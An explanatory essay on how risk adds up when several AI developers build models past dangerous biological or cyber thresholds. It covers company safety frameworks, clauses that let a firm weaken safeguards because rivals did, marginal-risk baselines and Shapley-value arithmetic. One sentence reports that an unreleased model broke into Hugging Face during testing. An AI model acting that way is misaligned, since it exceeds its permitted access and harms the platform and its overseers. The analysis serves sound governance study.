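# Total risk and each developer's share when many AI developers have the same dangerous capability

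## What it means for several developers to pass the same threshold

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer expert questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of these abilities could also help a person make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Each company tests and guards its own models, but the public is exposed to every company's models at once. The total danger therefore depends on how many companies have built a model with a given ability and how well each of them guards it. Similarly, one car's exhaust makes almost no difference to a city's air, but the exhaust from all the cars together makes the air bad.

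### Capability thresholds and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the other protections.

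Developers publish their thresholds in documents often called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment written with advisers from over 30 countries.

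Help with biological weapons is the usual example, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for it. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. A model passes the higher one, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

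To decide whether a model has passed the threshold, a developer starts with threat modelling. It works through the steps an attacker would have to take, usually with outside experts, and identifies where a model would remove a real obstacle. The developer cannot ask novices to build a weapon and see whether they succeed, so it tests the model on harmless or partial tasks that stand in for the hard steps. It decides in advance what score would be worrying.

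OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released on 3 September 2026, says that a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful assistance in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that novices mostly lack laboratory skill, especially the tacit skill people learn by doing lab work, so it ran four tests of that skill.

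| Test | OpenAI's cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The cut-offs are based on human experts' scores. For the virology questions, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the cut-off at roughly the score of an expert who beats 80% of the others. The last column adjusts for refusals because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge that a determined user might still extract. Astra cleared two of the four cut-offs on raw scores and three after the adjustment.

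OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, though it said that laboratory studies with real people might change that conclusion. It also suspects that two of the tests are close to saturated, meaning that models now score so well on them that the results carry little information. Astra missed the cut-off on all four of OpenAI's current tests for the next level, "Critical", which in biology means helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole engineering process without a human. When a company announces that its model has reached a biological threshold, it has usually made a judgement under uncertainty, after its tests failed to show that the model was safely below the threshold.

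A developer whose model passes a threshold should strengthen its protections. The Frontier Model Forum describes an "if-then" structure in which a developer whose model has the dangerous ability adds safeguards, then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release or further training. For its lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises filters for dangerous exchanges, exemptions only for trusted users, continual attempts to break its own defences, payments to outsiders who find holes, and security controls. For the higher threshold, it recommends that the whole industry be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers. It promises less for its own models, namely protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold, covering more kinds of use.

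### Absolute, marginal and total risk

A model passes a threshold when it has a certain dangerous capability. The risk is the chance that this capability leads to severe harm even with safeguards in place, and there are several ways to measure it when more than one developer is involved.

Suppose ten firms each have a model past the biological threshold, and each firm has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. These figures are invented. Real estimates are mostly qualitative, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, and any numbers developers do use tend to come from expert opinion, since there is no historical record to draw on.

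Each firm's absolute risk is the full risk that its own models pose, with no deduction for what the other nine do. Here it is 1% a year. Total risk, which some writers call aggregate or ecosystem risk, is the risk from all ten firms' models together. Anthropic makes this distinction in its policy, writing that earlier versions of the policy aimed at the company's "absolute risk levels" while society's concern is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

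Marginal risk is how much a model changes the risk compared with a baseline, so the term has no definite meaning unless the baseline is stated. Compared with a world without modern AI, one firm's model adds its full 1%. If the other nine models are already on sale, it might still add close to one percentage point, or it might add almost nothing if anyone who wanted to misuse it could get the same help from one of the others.

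A developer can also compare its models with a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, or a moving one, such as whatever is available when it assesses each new model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that moving baselines allow "risk creep", in which each model adds too little risk to cause alarm and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the total risk grows.

Each of the ten firms can truthfully say that its own model adds little to the danger, and all ten statements can be true at once. Yet if all ten firms withdrew their models, the danger from this source would be gone. While the models remain on the market, the total risk to the public may be several times larger than any one firm's figure, depending on how the ten risks are related. An official who heard the firms one at a time and found each argument sound would approve all ten, and might end up with a level of risk that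 the same official would have rejected at the start.

### Which developers have passed a high threshold

The puzzle matters in practice because more than one company has had dangerous models since 2025, at least in biology.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. Its tests included a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, probing by outside experts, and tasks on evading the screening that DNA suppliers carry out. As Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) records, the company was unable to rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help for which it had designed its "ASL-3" safeguards, and so it released the model with those safeguards on. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Anthropic now uses the term for sets of protections, and has pledged to keep this set or improve on it.)

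OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites, runs code and does multi-step research. OpenAI classified it as having "High capability in the biological domain". *Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers), explains that OpenAI chose this label as a precaution because it saw a risk that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help novices create biological agents capable of severe harm. Fourteen months later, OpenAI used much the same wording for GPT-6 Astra: "We are treating Astra as High capability in the biological and chemical domain." Bengio and colleagues similarly report that "multiple" companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

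The record on cyber capabilities is shorter, but one company's assessment is more definite. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model; it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. By the release date, OpenAI was no longer in doubt and wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra "is our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability". By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

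Google has reported a weaker result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its model from early 2026. The model reached the company's alert threshold for cyber ability but not the "Critical Capability Level" itself, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page on a site that tracks changes in companies' documents. The alert is an early warning that a model is getting close to that level. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a comparison of developers' testing, noted that an earlier Google model had also reached the alert threshold.

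Open-weight models need separate treatment because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can then monitor how people use the copies or take them back. Developers have also sometimes published little about dangerous abilities. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025, it found no biological or chemical testing for DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open-weight model. The best outside evidence from that period is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute. The lab tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, including 13 open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and the French company Mistral. The lab sorted all 18 using a yellow line, past which a model needs stronger mitigations and controlled deployment, and a red line, past which development or deployment should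 stop.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone. Only five of the 18 were closed, so any majority would include at least five open-weight models. This finding is weak, and the laboratory wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling to claim more. Still, "controlled deployment" is hardly an available remedy once people have downloaded a model.

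### Why the thresholds match only roughly

It would be convenient to add these cases up, but the companies are not all measuring the same thing.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use "critical" for different levels of capability. OpenAI's "Critical" is the step above its "High" threshold, while Google DeepMind uses the word for its main threshold, which its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given route. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", in some fields. A model below Google DeepMind's critical level may or may not be below OpenAI's High.

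The thresholds also differ in substance, more in cyber than in biology. Anthropic's lower biological threshold and OpenAI's High both concern people without specialist training making weapons of a known kind, so it seems fair to treat them as similar. In cyber, OpenAI's Critical level depends on what a model can do without human guidance, whereas Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro estimates how far a model could reduce the cost of a serious attack. A model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold in November 2025, so the company's absence from the cyber record is not evidence of how well its models can hack.

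Developers also use different baselines. Anthropic's higher biological threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta, according to the Frontier Model Forum, looks for "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. Under a rule like Meta's, the fifth company to build a model with a given dangerous capability might have nothing to report, because the first four companies' models already made the same outcomes possible. The number of declared crossings could then stop rising while the number of dangerous models kept growing.

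Standards of proof also vary. OpenAI says that Astra meets its Critical cyber threshold. In all the biological cases, evaluators could not rule out that the model met the threshold, so some of those models may fall short of it. In every case except the Shanghai tests, the company that built the model also chose the threshold and decided whether the model met it.

With those cautions, at least two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have had a model that reached a high biological threshold or was not ruled out of having reached it, and at least one, OpenAI, has had a model past a high cyber threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers both of the company's tiers for biological and related weapons, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers the same field as well as cyberattacks. Assessing a model is not evidence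 that it crossed a threshold, so neither company is in the count, though either might belong there. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also have thresholds and could add to the count. The open-weight group is the least certain part, because the Shanghai tests ended in July 2025 and do not cover anything released since.

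## The argument that one developer's share is small

A company whose model has passed a dangerous threshold can point out that its rivals' models have passed it too. From there it can argue as follows:

1. Other developers already have models with this dangerous capability, and they guard them no better than I guard mine.
2. My model therefore adds little to the total risk.
3. Only the difference I make should guide my decision.
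4. So I may proceed with my model, or lower my safeguards.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual, and evidence could refute either. Premise 2 is about the company's last-in contribution, which is the total risk with this developer minus the total risk without it, assuming every other developer carries on as before. Premise 3 is moral, so testing a model cannot confirm or refute it. Someone who accepts the first two premises can still hold that a company must not join in endangering the public, however little it adds to the risk. The argument also assumes that the model's benefits outweigh the small risk it adds, and few companies doubt this about their own products.

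A company needs more evidence to claim that it adds little risk when it lowers safeguards than when it releases a carefully guarded model. Releasing such a model may add very little risk if rivals' models are already available and poorly guarded. But if the company removes safeguards from a model already in wide use, it must show that the people who would now misuse it could and would have misused a rival's model anyway. That depends on what those people know and how easily they can switch.

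### Company policies that refer to rivals

Versions of this argument appear in companies' safety frameworks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed these frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025, at least six measured their own risk against competitors' models, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

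Anthropic's wording came closest to the numbered argument. In the May 2025 version of its policy, the company wrote that if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to pass it, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This wording includes premises 1 and 2 and the conclusion, but leaves premise 3 unstated. Anthropic coupled the clause with promises to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

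Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting government authorities. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company does not deploy a model at its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model at the Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development. Under the framework's section on marginal risk, which Williams and colleagues reprint, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has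 happened and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

That last condition sets a minimum for safeguards under OpenAI's clause, which Anthropic's lacked. But the minimum can fall, because a company that only has to be better guarded than a badly guarded rival can weaken its safeguards each time the rival does. If every developer began with comparable safeguards and followed OpenAI's rule, none could be the first to weaken them. The decline can start only if one developer ignores the rule, which is the case OpenAI wrote the clause for.

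Google DeepMind makes its point about safeguards rather than models. Its framework of September 2025 described certain safeguards whose "social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It also said the company might adjust the security around a model if publicly available models with weaker security had much the same abilities. If a thief can steal equally capable weights from another company, or download them, better security for Google DeepMind's copy protects the public less. But this observation can support two opposite policies. A company might relax a safeguard until others adopt it, or it might press for a limit that binds every developer at once. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was closer to the first policy. It said the company's own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, a line the company removed in September.

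Meta's "net new" rule can excuse the first company to build a dangerous model as well as the latecomers. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each have a model that is enough on its own to cause the scenario, neither model fits the definition, because the scenario would occur without it. The first company's model would stop counting as critical when the second company's arrived, even though nobody would be safer. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

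Microsoft and Amazon are weaker examples among the six. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Of the six, only Anthropic and OpenAI give a detailed justification for comparing themselves with rivals. Comparison with other companies' models was therefore common in the industry by late 2025, but fewer companies had said outright that they might lower their own protections because of those models. Anthropic and OpenAI had said so, as had Google DeepMind for security levels.

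### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and removed the sentence about a small increase. The company now describes the matter as a collective action problem, in which each party, by doing what seems best individually, helps produce a result they would all rather avoid. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

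Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis of the Responsible Scaling Policy, describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, while under the new one it begins with weaker future safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment when it lacked adequate safeguards, but it did not lower any safeguard already in use.

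When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several practical reasons. Its biological tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. They could no longer show that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections. Anthropic's example was a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers. The research organisation RAND describes meeting that standard as "currently not possible".

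Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still allows the small-share argument but attaches conditions to it. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower "keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks are unavoidable for a single company, but all the companies together could avoid them, and so could a government with authority over the companies.

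Anthropic applies the conditions in its Risk Reports, safety assessments that it publishes every three to six months. There it must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small. Anthropic has further duties if it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and relies even partly on a marginal risk analysis to go ahead. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its judgement, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it did to make the public aware of the risk and to encourage regulation.

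Normally the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. If the marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic judges whether the role is major. A major role does not automatically trigger an outside review, although the trust can ask for one.

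Anthropic has also made three promises that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
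| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two promises do not apply at the biological thresholds unless the model is also highly capable. They also leave a gap, since Anthropic has not promised to delay if several companies have highly capable models and one of them is careless, which is when the small-share argument is most tempting. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the promises do not cover, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

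### OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026

OpenAI's position is harder to determine because it has been rewriting its rules. In May 2026 it published a separate framework for legal compliance, and OpenAI (2026) stated that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. By August it had changed its mind about how well the *Preparedness Framework* fitted. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was because OpenAI had found that Astra might meet its Critical cyber threshold, and because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

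OpenAI kept using its old framework while it worked on the new one, and classified Astra under the old framework on 1 September. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still developing a framework for its new practices, which centre on structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a training run. The rules it published in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, cover a model from research through internal use to release, and then cover incidents. None of their headings concerns competitors. It is still unclear whether OpenAI will keep the marginal-risk clause, since rules about containment and monitoring could coexist with it.

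Meanwhile, OpenAI has argued publicly for common rules. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed "combining collective action among frontier labs with government interventions" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. The company then called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December. OpenAI left the exact thresholds open.

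Google DeepMind added the lower tier of thresholds to its framework in April 2026, and that revision may also have changed the September 2025 wording on rivals.

### What a company would have to know about its rivals

To check premise 1, a company that wants to lower its safeguards needs to know more than which models are on sale. Williams and colleagues break the task into three steps: establishing that the rival's model has passed the threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

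The first step is hard even for a company's own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated, or hard to compare with its own. If it overestimates the rival's abilities, it will wrongly conclude that the danger already exists.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider who sends a model a few thousand questions will not see all the protections behind it. Two companies may also use different techniques and reach the same level of protection. A company that misjudges a rival's safeguards will probably underestimate them, and may then weaken its own to match a level the rival never dropped to. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so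 a claim to have measured another company's deserves some suspicion. Competitive pressure pushes companies to overestimate their rivals' capabilities and underestimate their safeguards, because believing this saves them time and money.

Developers could reduce the uncertainty by testing one another's models, as they have sometimes done. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation is suitably strict. In October 2025, though, no company's framework explained how the company would carry out these checks.

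The last step of the argument depends on the kind of harm. A second poorly guarded model might add little risk of deliberate misuse if every attacker already knew about the first and could easily use it. But with accidental harm, such as a model sometimes giving dangerous medical advice, a second company that relaxes its protections exposes its own users too, even though the first model already exists.

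### Why a lone pause might make things worse

The best defence of going ahead begins with Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to promote the public benefit. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

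Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, has defended the change at length. According to Williams and Freund, one of his concerns is that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a high threshold, since doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund find this persuasive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause, honour it and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, though their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative.

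This defence is a stronger claim than premise 2 of the numbered argument, which is that a company's participation adds a little risk. The defence implies that participation may reduce risk, because the world would be more dangerous if the company stepped back. To support that, a company would have to show that it is more careful than its rivals, that its research or example changes what they do, and that its own progress does not push them to move faster. These are difficult to show, partly because the people best placed to judge them work for the company, and every developer can believe that it is the responsible one.

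The defence supports continued development better than it supports weaker safeguards. A company can stay at the frontier while keeping any protection that costs it little, and Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. Some newer protections are more expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a job needs. A company might well notice that increase if its rivals did not have the same expense. The case for matching rivals' weaker protections is therefore strongest for the most expensive safeguards and very weak for the cheap ones.

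Some evidence suggests that a company can pause for a while without losing its place. OpenAI paused one kind of training for about two weeks in the summer of 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI says that decision hurt it competitively. But these were short pauses to fix specific problems, whereas Anthropic is worried about a company that has to wait for protections nobody yet knows how to build.

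A pause can also inform other people. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had paused under its old policy, it would have sent a credible signal that it took the risk seriously, and might have prompted the collective action it says is needed. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which the company finds the risk unacceptably high and then justifies deployment anyway. Anthropic could reply that governments have shown little interest in safety rules, and that ambiguous test results are a poor way to warn people. Both sides are guessing how politicians and competitors would react, and whether a lone pause is wise depends largely on that reaction. Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic's efforts seem to fall short of what its own argument calls for.

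### Rivals' models as the baseline

Even if a company gets all its facts right, the small-share argument has a serious flaw because every other company can use it too. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, trace the problem to the choice between a pre-AI baseline, such as the world of 2023, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently say which baseline they are using. Their warning about post-AI baselines resembles the Frontier Model Forum's warning about risk creep, in which each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

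Suppose, with invented figures, that every company approves a release if it adds no more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with the models already on the market, and that the public would accept a total of 2%. Four releases that each add half a point reach that limit. Later releases of the same size still pass the test, and after twenty the total is 10%, even though every company has been honest and done the arithmetic correctly. A company can also get a large increase in risk past the test by splitting it up, since one model that adds two points would fail but four successive models that add half a point each would pass.

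A company using a pre-AI baseline would have to count all the risk its model adds to a world without AI, so it could no longer point to rivals' models to make its own share look small. This baseline still would not limit the total risk. If each company could add up to 1% on this measure, twenty companies could all comply and leave the public facing far more than 2%. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state their baseline and be more open about risk factors, but also to prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

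The same flaw affects decisions to lower safeguards. Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall. In the fast one, a single developer drops its protections and the others quickly follow to avoid a disadvantage, which lets the least responsible company set the standard for all. In the slow one, each company makes small reductions that seem reasonable on their own, and the total risk rises unnoticed. Williams and colleagues think both are plausible while no regulator monitors the total risk.

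Williams and colleagues also point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. When safety rules use comparisons, it is usually to maintain standards. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less clear. To Williams and colleagues, it appears to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to secure their own, but they are unsure whether it allows this for other safeguards. They do not reject every comparison with rivals, but they argue that companies should not treat the practice as an accepted standard until it has had much more analysis and public debate.

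Anthropic's 2026 rules partly address the problem by requiring the company to report its absolute risk and to explain itself when industry-wide risk is high. This makes it hard for the company to use its own small share to obscure the total. But Anthropic has set no level of total risk at which it must stop. If the board and the trust agree, it can publicly report that industry-wide risk is high and still go ahead because its own share is small.

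## How separate risks add up to a total

Because of how probabilities combine, one company's share of the risk can be small even when the industry's total is high. The gap between the shares and the total can be very small or very large, depending on how dangerous the companies are.

### The chance of at least one disaster

Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i's models cause a disaster in a given year. Assume at first that the developers' risks are independent, so that a disaster at one firm does not change the probability of a disaster at another, and that no firm's probability changes when a rival enters or leaves the market. Assume also that a second disaster would add no harm to the first, which is strictly true only of something like human extinction.

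The public escapes only if every developer avoids a disaster. Developer i does so with probability 1 − pᵢ, and because the risks are independent, the probability that they all do is the product of these numbers. Total risk is what remains:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If ten firms each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.56%. Adding the ten risks gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts a year more than once when more than one firm causes a disaster.

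Extra years have the same effect as extra firms. If the ten firms each run a 1% annual risk for a decade, the public faces a hundred separate 1% chances, and the total risk is 63%. *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015) applied this formula to laboratories that study potential pandemic viruses. The virologist Ron Fouchier had put the chance of an infection escaping from his own laboratory at one in a million per year. Klotz preferred a rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, based on US government statistics. At that rate, one laboratory has a 2% chance of an escape over ten years, and thirty laboratories have a 45% chance of at least one. But closing any one of the thirty would lower the 45% by only about 1.1 percentage points.

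### What each developer adds

The same formula gives each developer's last-in contribution. Without developer i, the product loses one factor, and subtracting the total without i from the total with it leaves:

Last-in contribution of i = pᵢ × ∏(1 − pⱼ), where the product covers every developer j except i

This is the probability that developer i causes a disaster and no other developer does. Developer i's staying out would have prevented a disaster only in that case.

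The table applies both formulas to ten identical firms.

| Risk per firm | Total risk | Last-in contribution of each firm | Sum of the ten contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.56% | 0.91% | 9.14% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 3.15% | 31.5% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 3.87% | 38.7% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 2.68% | 26.8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.10% | 0.98% |

If each of ten firms has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, their last-in contributions (how much the total risk would fall if each firm alone left) add up to 9.14%, less than half a percentage point below the total risk. At 50% per firm, a disaster is almost certain, but each firm can truthfully say that its departure would only lower the risk from 99.9% to 99.8%. The ten contributions then add up to about 1%, so nearly 99 percentage points of the total risk are missing from the firms' figures.

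The risk missing from the last-in contributions is the chance that two or more firms would each have caused a disaster. Such harm is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause, so removing any one cause would not prevent it. As the firms become more dangerous, overdetermined cases make up more of the total.

With ten identical firms, each firm's last-in contribution rises until each firm's own risk reaches 10%, and then it falls. (With n identical firms, the peak is at 1/n.) A regulator who saw only last-in contributions would therefore think an industry with a 50% risk per firm was about nine times safer than one with a 1% risk per firm. The contribution falls because the other firms' risks rise. It is proportional to the firm's own pᵢ, so a firm cannot shrink its contribution by becoming more dangerous itself.

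The same arithmetic makes the first withdrawals look pointless. If the ten firms at 50% withdrew one at a time, the first five withdrawals would lower the total by only three points, from 99.9% to 96.9%, while the last two would lower it by 75 points, from 75% to zero.

### Three developers in a race

A similar calculation came up in an online discussion of "marginal risk is bs", a post by the AI researcher David Krueger. Krueger argued that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should, naively, be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with a case where one developer's marginal risk is a much smaller fraction of the total.

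Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Whoever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made the system safe, in which case it prevents later dangerous systems from doing harm. Otherwise everyone dies. With n developers, the chance that at least one of them builds such a system is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, and there is a 90% chance that the first system is unsafe:

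- One developer: 80% × 90% = 72%
- Two developers: 96% × 90% = 86.4%
- Three developers: 99.2% × 90% = 89.28%

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, which is about 1/31 of the total risk, compared with a naive estimate of one-third. The first developer had already added most of the risk.

The total in this example can never exceed 90%, however many developers join, because the first system determines the outcome for everyone. The independent-risk formula, which the example does not use, would give 97.8% for three separate risks of 72%. Krueger accepted the correction and noted that the naive estimate is more accurate when the risks are small, as it is for the ten firms at 1%. The commenter agreed that calculating this way leaves out the possibility that the developers coordinate.

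### Dividing the whole total with the Shapley value

Last-in contributions can leave most of the risk assigned to nobody. The best-known method for dividing the risk so that the shares always sum to the total is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. According to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008), it has become a central concept in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together.

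Imagine that the developers arrive one at a time, and write down how much each one raises the total risk when it arrives. Then do the same for every possible order of arrival and take each developer's average. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In symbols:

Shapley share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ R(S with i) − R(S) ]

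S is a group of developers other than i, |S| is the number of developers in it, and R(S) is the total risk if the developers in S were the only ones. The sum covers every possible S, including the empty group. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of all arrival orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before i.

In the three-developer race, the first to arrive adds 72 percentage points to the total risk, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. Each developer is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, so its Shapley share is the average of these, 29.76%, and the three shares sum to 89.28%. With ten firms that each carry a 50% risk, the first arrival adds 50 points, the next 25, then 12.5, down to 0.1 for the tenth. The average is 9.99%, about a hundred times what a firm adds when it arrives last. With ten firms at 1%, each firm's Shapley share is 0.956%, close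 to the 1% it would add alone, so the choice of method hardly matters.

*Shapley values* (2019), an essay by Nuño Sempere, gives an extreme example. Ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each person's last-in contribution is zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway, but each person's Shapley share is a tenth of the damage.

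Shapley derived his method from four conditions that people might expect any fair division to meet, and no other method meets them all. The shares must sum to the total. Two firms that would add the same amount to every group must get equal shares, and a firm that would add nothing to any group must get zero. A firm's share of two separate risks combined must equal the sum of its shares of each.

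*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the risk of an extreme event among AI agents' actions. Under this method, an action gets a zero share only if it has no effect on the risk "in any context". The tenth firm at 50% adds almost nothing to the total risk when there are already nine others like it, but it would add 50 percentage points if it were the only one, so its share is not zero.

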